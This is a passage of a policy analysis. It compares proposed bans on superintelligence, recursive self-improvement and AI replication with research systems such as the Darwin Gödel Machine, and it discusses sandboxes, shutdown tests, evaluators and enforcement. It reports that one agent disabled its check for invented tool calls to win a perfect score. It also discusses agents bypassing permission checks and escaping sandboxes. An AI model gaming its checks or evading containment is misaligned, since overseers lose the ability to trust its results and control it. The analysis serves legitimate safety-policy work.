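The critic also objects that the condition adds little protection. Whether that is true depends on how quickly regulators can enforce the rest of the plan. Suppose they test each company's AI every six months, and its ability, by some measure, doubles every year. Its ability would then grow by about 41% between tests. If AI-led research cut the doubling time to one month, it would grow 64-fold, and a model could pass the limit on general intelligence long before the next test. If regulators could monitor development continuously,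 the ban on AIs improving AIs would add much less protection.

The definition of found systems also leaves unclear whether it covers programs written by language models. No person wrote the code by hand, but an optimization process didn't necessarily find it either. If the model writes many versions and only the one that scores best on a test is kept, the result looks more like a found system. A law would have to specify how much searching makes a program count as found.

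### Bills to study the problem

The first relevant bills in the US Congress would have the government study these abilities before deciding what to forbid. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a testing program for advanced AI and, within 360 days of enactment, recommend a permanent system of oversight based on the results. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the plan would have to analyze "self-replication capabilities" and "scheming behaviors", among other risks.

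Representative Brad Sherman's AI Research and Threat Assessment Act also names replication. According to Sherman's office, it would support research on detecting and preventing "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication", and AI systems setting their own goals. Replication is the only item on that list that an observer can see and count. A regulator can check whether a program has copied itself to another computer, but there is no agreed test for ambition.

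### The British bill

ControlAI also drafted a bill for the United Kingdom, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would prohibit superintelligent AI, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start work toward an international agreement, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

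The bill's definition covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would create new criminal offenses punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It would also require the government to seek a global ban.

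Self-improvement and replication do not appear in that definition, although Sobel described superintelligent AI in Parliament as "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". A minister's or sponsor's speech can sometimes help a British court interpret an unclear law, but it cannot add a new offense. Whether the bill would restrict self-improving or self-copying AI therefore depends on what counts as a precursor, and ControlAI's description of the draft does not list any precursors.

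The precursors matter because nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower a government. An enforceable ban has to identify something inspectors can find earlier, much as nuclear treaties control enriched uranium before anyone builds a bomb.

The bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an individual legislator rather than the government. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

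### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, on September 23, 2026. It contains three measures, each applying to a different set of systems: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a ban on systems with "precursor" traits, and a temporary pause on advanced AI.

The definition of superintelligence appears to have narrowed before the bill came out. In a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill instead covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. AI that only matched human performance would not qualify on this basis. A system also counts as superintelligent under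 the bill if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The precursor ban reaches much further. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, as Reason reports. Its article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five of them. They are the ability to:

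- "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development"
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess or fund a system with any one of these traits, or deploy it, even inside their own organization. The ban on possession would affect people who download a model they didn't build. Companies that never release their models would still be affected by the ban on internal deployment.

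Several of the traits have no obvious threshold. A program that bluffs at poker deceives humans, at least in the everyday sense. "Greatly accelerate" could mean twice as fast or ten times as fast, though a system that automates AI research would be covered at any speed. "Modify its own functions" could mean retraining its own weights, rewriting its instructions or only changing a setting. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the precursor ban is separate from the pause and applies its own test. The ban has already been criticized as so broad that it would outlaw today's leading models.

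The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The missing definition matters less because the prohibition rests on five listed traits, and the first and last cover much of what people usually mean by the phrase. Neither trait requires the improvement to be recursive, so an AI system that sped up research on somebody else's model could have a forbidden trait without improving itself.

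The pause would begin at once and apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company using 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach that number in about 29 days. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Afterward, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

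Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to their summary, companies could also face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or revoking its right to operate. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A developer who carried on after seeing an agent sometimes rewrite its own permissions in tests might therefore be liable, even without intending to build a self-modifying system.

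The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for research, but a safety laboratory may need a dangerous system in order to study it. For example, a team that trains a small model to deceive people, so that it can test ways of detecting deception, develops and possesses a system with one of the listed traits. Without an exemption, that system would be illegal even if the team's intentions were good.

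Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Cappelletti also reports that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

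### Narrower bans on self-improvement

A few days later, Representative Ro Khanna announced a different kind of ban, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would forbid models that recursively self-improve and models that alter, without human involvement, their main goals or the systems for containing them and shutting them down. Both prohibitions would stay in force until the government sets up safeguards and an agency gives its approval. These terms come from a summary Khanna gave to the broadcaster CNBC, not from legal text, because the bill itself was not available to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, on September 29.

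Khanna's proposal focuses as much on the controls around a model as on its abilities. A new agency would license training and deployment and set standards for sandboxes and kill switches. Independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. Knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness, the standard in the Sanders and Casar bill. Researchers could legally develop self-improving systems with approval, although the summary does not explain what they would have to prove to get it.

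The summary leaves open how much human involvement takes a system outside the ban. For example, a model might choose a change to its own training, write the code and run the test, while a person only clicks a button to accept the result. The ban would apply to this system if "recursively self-improve" covers any loop in which a model's work makes its successor better. If the term covers only models that do everything alone, a company could avoid the ban by having a person approve each result.

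In November, Casar took up the narrower idea of banning recursive self-improvement (RSI). On November 5, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. The next day, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on November 11, he called for a "skinny bill" and said that "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until people had better control of the situation. He thought the bill should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract some Republicans.

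When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which does not define RSI. A skinny bill would have to define it, because it would have no list of other traits. The drafters could borrow the Act's wording about automating or greatly accelerating AI research, which would target the effect on progress, or its wording about a system modifying its own functions, which would target the mechanism. A laboratory whose engineers use one model to design the next might be covered only by the first wording, while a small agent that rewrites its own instructions might be covered only by the second, even if it has no effect on AI research.

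METR's estimate also affects two objections to *A Narrow Path*. If AI now causes most of the acceleration at a leading company, that company would lose far more from a rule against using AI to improve AI than it would have in 2024, which strengthens the critic's objection about such losses. The objection that the rule would prevent little is weaker, because the acceleration it was meant to stop has begun.

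The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that contains no ban, would have the government track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides. Congressman Pat Harrigan, who leads the bill with Whitesides, says it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology the "visibility it needs". They presented it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Regular measurements could help legislators drafting a ban choose a threshold for "greatly accelerate", which currently has no number attached.

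### What the rules target

The proposed bans use three kinds of trigger: what an AI system can do, whether it improves itself or other AI, and whether it copies itself.

| Proposal | Capability | Self-improvement | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement (2024) | Weapons, cyberattacks, power-seeking, deception | Forbidden without human approval and assistance | Forbidden without human approval and assistance |
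| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Escape, unpredictable abilities, superhuman general intelligence | Forbidden for found systems | No separate condition |
| UK bill (2026) | Power to override human authorities | Not in the main definition | Not in the main definition |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Superhuman performance, hacking, weapons design, deception | Automating AI research, modifying its own functions | Not among the five traits above |
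| Khanna's planned bill (2026) | Changing its own objectives or controls | Forbidden until an agency approves | Controls against escape |
| Casar's "skinny bill" (2026) | None announced | Forbidden, with no definition yet | None announced |

None of this wording mentions heritable variation or selection. The Beijing statement comes closest, because its reference to new AI systems of similar or greater ability covers altered copies, and so includes reproduction with variation. But the statement applies whether or not some copies leave more descendants than others, so a thousand identical unapproved copies would violate it without any evolution taking place.

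AI could also evolve without crossing that line. When people download, alter and share open-weight models, a person approves and carries out every copy, as the statement requires, but the models can still meet Lewontin's conditions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose central control over AI reproduction, which would cover this case, but none of the bans in the table adopts it.

Legislators have a practical reason to prefer hacking ability and self-copying to selection as triggers for a ban. An inspector can check a single model for either. Selection happens across a population over time, so detecting it requires records of which versions descended from which, how they differed and how many copies each one left. A research archive may contain these records, but for models that spread across the internet, somebody would first have to require people to keep them.

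## Which projects each ban would prohibit

A literal evolution ban would prohibit POET, whose two-legged walkers exist only in a simple simulation. It might not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), whose agents rewrite their own code. Two of the rules that campaigners and legislators have proposed would prohibit the DGM and allow POET.

The table below applies four rules:

- The evolution ban forbids AI systems that reproduce with heritable variation and selection and have no fixed end point.
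- "No AIs improving AIs" is the condition from *A Narrow Path*, which applies only to found systems, meaning AI that people find through mathematical optimization.
- The precursor clause of S. 5493, the Sanders and Casar bill, forbids any system with a listed trait. The verdicts use the five traits described in the previous section.
- A "control rule" would forbid AI systems from reproducing outside human control. Here that means people must decide how many copies exist and where they run, and must be able to stop them.

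It also includes two comparison cases. One is an ordinary hyperparameter search, in which a program trains a network from scratch many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keeps the best result. The other is a company running many identical copies of one model for its customers.

| | Evolution ban | No AIs improving AIs | Precursor clause | Control rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
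| POET | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AlphaEvolve | Not covered | Covered when it improves AI | Unclear | Not covered |
| DGM | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hyperagents | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Not covered, but one trial is unclear |
| Hyperparameter search | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Identical copies | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the model has a listed trait | Not covered |

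No court has applied any of these rules, so the verdicts are interpretations, and some are close.

### Does the DGM have a fixed end point?

POET meets every condition of the evolution ban because its walkers are neural networks that evolve in Lewontin's sense and its designers set no final course for them to solve. AlphaEvolve falls outside the ban because it usually evolves programs that are not AI systems, and each run has a fixed measure of success.

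The DGM is harder to classify. Its main run stopped after 80 iterations, but an iteration limit can't count as a fixed end point. Every run, including POET's, stops when the money runs out, so the ban would otherwise cover nothing.

The DGM's benchmark raises a more serious doubt about whether the ban would prohibit it. The DGM has a fixed target, like the bridge engineer's software, which the ban exempts. It tries to increase the share of benchmark tasks its agents solve, which cannot exceed 100%. Yet it also keeps low-scoring agents in an archive in case they lead to better ones, and Zhang and colleagues call its search open-ended. They define an open-ended system as one that keeps inventing "without a fixed objective or predefined end", which fits the DGM's archive better than its benchmark.

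A weaker argument is that no AI system has reproduced, because every agent uses the same frozen model. Zhang and colleagues define an agent as a program that may call a foundation model, so by their definition a new program is a new agent. The agents also differ in what they can do, as their benchmark scores show.

A researcher could easily get around the end-point clause by adding an instruction to stop when an agent solves every task, and the run would proceed exactly as before. If drafters deleted the clause, the ban would clearly cover the DGM, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary engineering.

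### Where the evolution ban goes too far

One example is population-based training, which Gong and colleagues mention among the settings related to self-improving AI. A laboratory might train 20 networks at once. Periodically, the worst networks copy the weights of the best ones and continue with a slightly different learning rate. The networks vary, inherit their weights and leave unequal numbers of copies, so they meet Lewontin's three conditions. The method falls outside the ban only because it has a fixed target, such as accuracy at recognizing images.

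An ordinary hyperparameter search does much the same job as an evolutionary one, but it doesn't evolve anything, because each trial starts from scratch instead of inheriting from an earlier one. Without the end-point clause, one of two teams tuning the same product by similar methods could therefore break the law while the other did not, and it is hard to see what danger that distinction would prevent.

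Even with the clause, the ban could apply to people who share altered open-weight models, since that process has no set end point. But nobody runs the process. A student who uploads one altered model cannot know whether other people will build on it, and the upload would become part of an illegal process only if they did.

### What the evolution ban misses

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the rise would be steep even if the estimate had a large error.

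An evolution ban might not cover any of this work. If Claude finds a better training method, engineers adopt it, and the company trains a single model to replace the old one, there is no archive of competing variants and no variant has more descendants than another. The ban might forbid a $22,000 DGM run that leaves Claude's weights unchanged, while allowing Claude to lead research that produces new weights.

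Rana and Singh mention another system that the ban could miss. In Continual Harness, an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run, and can combine this with updates to its model. If each version overwrites the last, the agent can change a great deal without competing against other versions of itself.

The condition against AIs improving AIs would cover both examples. The precursor clause would cover at least Continual Harness, because that agent modifies its own functions. Both rules apply to what an AI system does to itself or to other AIs, so neither requires a population.

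### Is agent code a found system?

The DGM uses Claude to edit its agent code. Claude's weights came from training, so Claude is plainly a found system. It is less clear whether the agent code is one, because the DGM selects among many versions of it, but each edit is ordinary programming that a person could have done.

*A Narrow Path* would forbid both the DGM and Hyperagents if the whole agent counts as the system being improved. Claude is part of that agent, so on this reading one AI system built on weights found through training has improved another.

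The same reading would also forbid some ordinary work. If an office worker asks ChatGPT to improve the instructions for a customer-service chatbot, an AI has improved an AI, and both run on weights found by training. Drafters could exclude this case by limiting the rule to changes in weights, but that would also exempt the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), because both it and the office worker use a model to improve the text or code around a frozen model. The DGM does this repeatedly and automatically, so a rule aimed at it would have to refer to that automated loop.

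Whether AlphaEvolve would break the rule depends on its task. Redesigning an image classifier would break it, but planning warehouse routes would not. Its work on the Gemini kernel is a less clear case, because a faster kernel leads to a better model only if Google uses the savings for more training.

POET falls outside the rule because a hand-written algorithm trains its walkers. If a language model designed the courses, the rule would probably apply. Read literally, the rule also covers some hyperparameter searches, because they fit a small statistical model to past trials and use it to choose the next settings, which means one found system is improving another. But this method is decades old, and nobody has proposed banning it.

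### Does faster training accelerate AI research?

One trait in the precursor clause is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is too little to count as a great acceleration.

The word "automate" is a bigger problem for Google, because AlphaEvolve's kernel work automated one step of AI research. The clause would cover that work if "the process" of research means any part of it, but it would then also cover a hyperparameter search, which automates the choice of settings. If the phrase means the whole process, the clause would not cover AlphaEvolve, since people still choose its targets and write its evaluators.

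The DGM more obviously conflicts with the clause because it can modify its own functions. The clause applies to capacities, so it would cover an agent that edits only a copy of its code, since that agent could rewrite the original if it had access. The DGM as a whole also changes the code it runs on. Using a frozen model would not be a good defense, because the clause as reported refers to functions and does not mention weights.

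Running even one copy of a model that can hack into computers would be illegal. Replication is not among the five traits, so it would be legal to run a thousand copies of a harmless model.

### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Reason argues that S. 5493 would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today, citing a September press release in which the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, wrote that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities, and either one is enough to make a system illegal. Reason accepts that it is debatable whether the acceleration at Anthropic is "great", but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

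If the sponsors' description is accurate, the charge is correct. The ban would then also prohibit AlphaEvolve, the DGM and Hyperagents, because each depends on a model from a leading laboratory. Google could be breaking the law just by running Gemini, whatever it used AlphaEvolve for.

The best reply is that laws against dangerous things often have to apply before anything goes wrong. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that product liability, export controls, and health and safety law already impose liability for risky conditions that precede harm. A factory that stores explosives carelessly can break the law even if nothing explodes. The sponsors could therefore accept the charge and say that they want to stop models able to automate AI research.

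That reply justifies banning precursors, but it doesn't justify the bill's phrase "greatly accelerate," which is a fuzzy threshold. According to the same essay, an AI ban needs crisp thresholds, and companies would exploit fuzzy ones.

The sponsors could also adopt the narrower reading, in which a system must automate the whole process of AI research. Claude would not yet qualify, because it leads 26% of the work at Anthropic and does so under supervision. This reading is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' press release, and a model that can hack would still be banned under it. It also fits poorly with the purpose of the clause, because a precursor ban may have little time left to work once a model can run all of AI research.

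Casar also hopes that AI will lead to "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. The bill could allow a specialized program that reads X-rays. It seems less likely to allow a general model that helps doctors but can also write software that hacks into computers.

### Does starting a run approve every descendant?

The scope of the control rule depends on what people have to approve. If every copy needs its own approval, as one reading of the Beijing statement requires, the DGM reproduces outside human control.

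Approving each agent would be practical for the DGM. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 80 agents would take 20 hours over a two-week run. At the same rate, reviewing the nearly 6,000 programs in a three-week run the size of Klarna's would take about 1,500 hours. A law that required separate approval would therefore be a minor burden for some loops and would effectively ban others.

A person can reasonably approve a whole run at once if they know what they are agreeing to, which requires fixing in advance how many copies the run may make, where the copies run, what they can access and when the run ends. The DGM's settings fix most of this, so the table lists it as being under human control. Someone who starts a loop with no limit on copies and a cloud account to pay for them cannot foresee what they are approving.

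Someone can approve an agent's reproduction without approving everything its descendants do. The DGM's researchers did not approve of the agent that disabled their check for invented tool calls, and a reviewer who read that edit would probably have rejected it. Separate approval is therefore worth the time when there are few agents and they have broad permissions.

The main Hyperagents experiments are under human control for the same reasons as the DGM. The trial in which agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents is harder to classify. People still controlled how many agents there were and where they ran, but agents decided which of them reproduced. The trial would be legal if control means being able to limit and stop reproduction, but illegal if it also means choosing the parents, as a dog breeder does.

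A control rule would cover a case that an evolution ban misses. A deployed model that copied itself to a stranger's server would break the control rule with its first copy, even if that copy was identical. But the rule would not cover Claude's research at Anthropic.

### The DGM under Rana and Singh's test

Rana and Singh do not assess the DGM themselves, but applying their five properties to it gives this result:

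| Property | In the DGM | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A program creates new agents without asking anyone | Yes |
| Heredity | Each child starts with its parent's code, prompts and tools | Yes |
| Variation | Agents rewrite their code and add tools | Yes |
| Selection | Benchmark scores affect which agents become parents | Yes |
| Access to the environment | Agents can run commands, inside a container with limited network access | Partly |

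The DGM has the first four properties in full. Only the fifth, access, is doubtful. Rana and Singh list command shells and connections to other software as forms of access, so a strict assessor would mark all five as present.

The result is correct but not very informative, because a popular coding assistant might also have all five properties. Its maker starts new copies automatically, saves what users teach it, lets it write tools, and promotes the versions customers like. An assessor would also need to check that the properties form a loop. For instance, selection does not act on a saved memory if that memory never affects which version the maker copies.

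The thresholds that Rana and Singh attach to release decisions distinguish better between safe and unsafe loops. There are six, and the DGM seems to satisfy three:

- **No autonomous cloud acquisition.** The DGM gives agents no means of renting computers.
- **No unsupervised self-deployment.** Agents do not release themselves to users.
- **Sandboxed execution.** Agents run in isolated containers.

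The DGM clearly fails the requirement for independent logging of high-risk tool calls, a gap that let one agent disable its check.

The other two thresholds go beyond the safeguards described for the DGM. One requires agent variants to be signed and revocable. A signature would let a computer check which agent it is running, and revoking the signature would signal every computer to refuse that agent. Anyone can download the DGM's public code and start a new line of agents that nobody can revoke.

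The last threshold is a set of shutdown tests, chosen in advance, that check whether an agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions. The DGM stops agents with time limits, which work whether or not the agent cooperates. These limits are enough inside a container, but they don't show what the agent would do outside one.

By these standards, the DGM is suitable for supervised research, but its agents are not ready for release. This verdict is more useful than a ban on the whole method because it shows what the researchers would have to fix.

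### Three narrower rules

One alternative is to allow evolutionary loops in a sandbox under a license. The main difficulty is that a newer model may escape a sandbox that contained an older one. A license for the DGM with Claude 3.5 Sonnet should not automatically cover the same code with a 2026 model, so each license would need to name the model and lapse when the researchers replace it.

A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about as much as a used car, and a university group could not justify spending three times that to apply for approval. Regulators could publish standard conditions for small runs and save full reviews for runs with stronger models or more access.

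A rule could also require researchers to keep the evaluator and the method for choosing parents fixed. The DGM and the main Hyperagents experiments already meet this requirement, but the Hyperagents parent-selection trial would need special permission. POET, the least dangerous of the four projects, would have the most trouble complying, because its obstacle courses evolve along with the walkers, so the test keeps changing.

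Keeping the evaluator fixed also doesn't make it reliable. The agent that disabled its check got a perfect score from an evaluator that never changed. Gong and colleagues note that a fixed but biased evaluator can still distort selection, and they suggest including security checks when choosing candidates.

Whether such a check is a penalty or a requirement can change which agent wins. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks but gets around a permission check, while agent B solves 40% and follows the rules. With a penalty of 5 points, A still wins by 45 to 40. If breaking permissions disqualifies an agent, B wins regardless of A's score. A law that required disqualification would be a stronger safeguard than one that only required the evaluator to stay the same, provided the agent could not tamper with the evidence.

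The third option is to require records of descent. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. *How to Count AIs* explains why the law might need such records. When an AI causes harm, a court first has to work out which AI did it, and that is difficult when agents can copy themselves, split and merge.

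The article distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action to a responsible person or company, and "thick" identification tells one agent from another. If a descendant of the DGM's cheating agent later caused damage, thin identification would show who ran it, and thick identification would show which other agents might have inherited the same fault. Thin identification is usually enough for a thousand identical copies, because they all have the same faults.

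Records don't prevent anything by themselves, but they are cheap for a laboratory that already keeps an archive.

The three rules work best together because each makes up for a weakness in the others. A license limits where agents can go, an independent check limits which ones reproduce, and records help people find the descendants of any agent that wrongly passes the check. None of the three would cover Claude's research at Anthropic unless it also applied to AI development without an archive.

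### Covering research without an archive

For that, a law would need a trigger that doesn't depend on a population. Gong and colleagues offer a possible one by distinguishing systems that only keep changes for later use from systems that change how future updates are generated, evaluated or accepted. They call the second kind "recursive development". They also measure how much of the loop, from setting tasks to committing changes, a system completes without outside intervention.

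Hyperagents is a clear example of recursive development because its agents rewrite their own procedure for making improvements. AlphaEvolve is a partial example because the instructions it uses to request new programs also evolve. Claude's work at Anthropic would count whenever it changes how the company trains or tests later models, although people still supervise it. A law could allow such work up to some level of autonomy and require approval beyond that.

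Choosing the level is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* began because there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Legislators could limit the share of research that AI leads to half. Anthropic reports a share of 26%, but that figure comes from ratings by its own models. A company near the limit would also have a reason to describe more of the work as led by people.

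A simpler proposal, published on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2026), is that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for research on frontier AI, while everyone else may. The frontier would continue to advance, contrary to the post's argument that it would stop by definition, because the second-best laboratory could use the top model to build a better one. That laboratory would then take first place and become subject to the restriction. The proposal might still keep any one company from pulling far ahead.

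### Could inspectors find a small run?

The training runs that S. 5493 would pause need thousands of chips for weeks, and inspectors could look for that much hardware. The DGM does not train any models, and its main run cost roughly $1,600 a day, an amount that a busy software team could also spend. Much of that money went to using other companies' models.

The companies that supply the models are best placed to notice a project like the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Anthropic could see an account that repeatedly asks Claude to edit the same coding agent and then solve the same benchmark tasks. But the DGM also used an OpenAI model to diagnose failures, so neither company would see the whole process. Ordinary developers also test their agents on benchmarks and then edit them, so this pattern would not by itself identify a prohibited project.

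Even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose 100 of a supplier's million accounts run forbidden loops. A detector that catches 90% of the loops and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 90 offenders and about 10,000 innocent customers, and inspectors would have to check them all.

Researchers who run a model on their own computer would avoid even this scrutiny, because no supplier sees their requests. The Qwen model used in the Mendel Gödel Machine has 35 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card, so rules that track large shipments of AI chips would not help identify these projects.

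Inspectors would learn about small runs mainly from published papers, public code and people who report their colleagues. A ban would first stop researchers who publish their methods and safety problems, as the DGM's creators did. The threat of a long prison sentence would also deter some others, even if they were unlikely to be caught. But a determined group could continue in secret with little risk.

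The work of leading laboratories is much easier to inspect because these laboratories have large data centers, many employees and financial records. An auditor inside a company could check directly which models its staff were using, and even outsiders can sometimes find clues. Willison noticed a sharp rise in AI spending per researcher in late July and guessed that OpenAI's staff had just begun using the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

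Copies that escape human control may also leave evidence, because they run on other people's computers. A company has reason to investigate and report a stranger's agent running on its servers. Enforcement is therefore most realistic for large-scale AI research and for reproduction outside human control, and least realistic for the small laboratory loops that a literal evolution ban would forbid.
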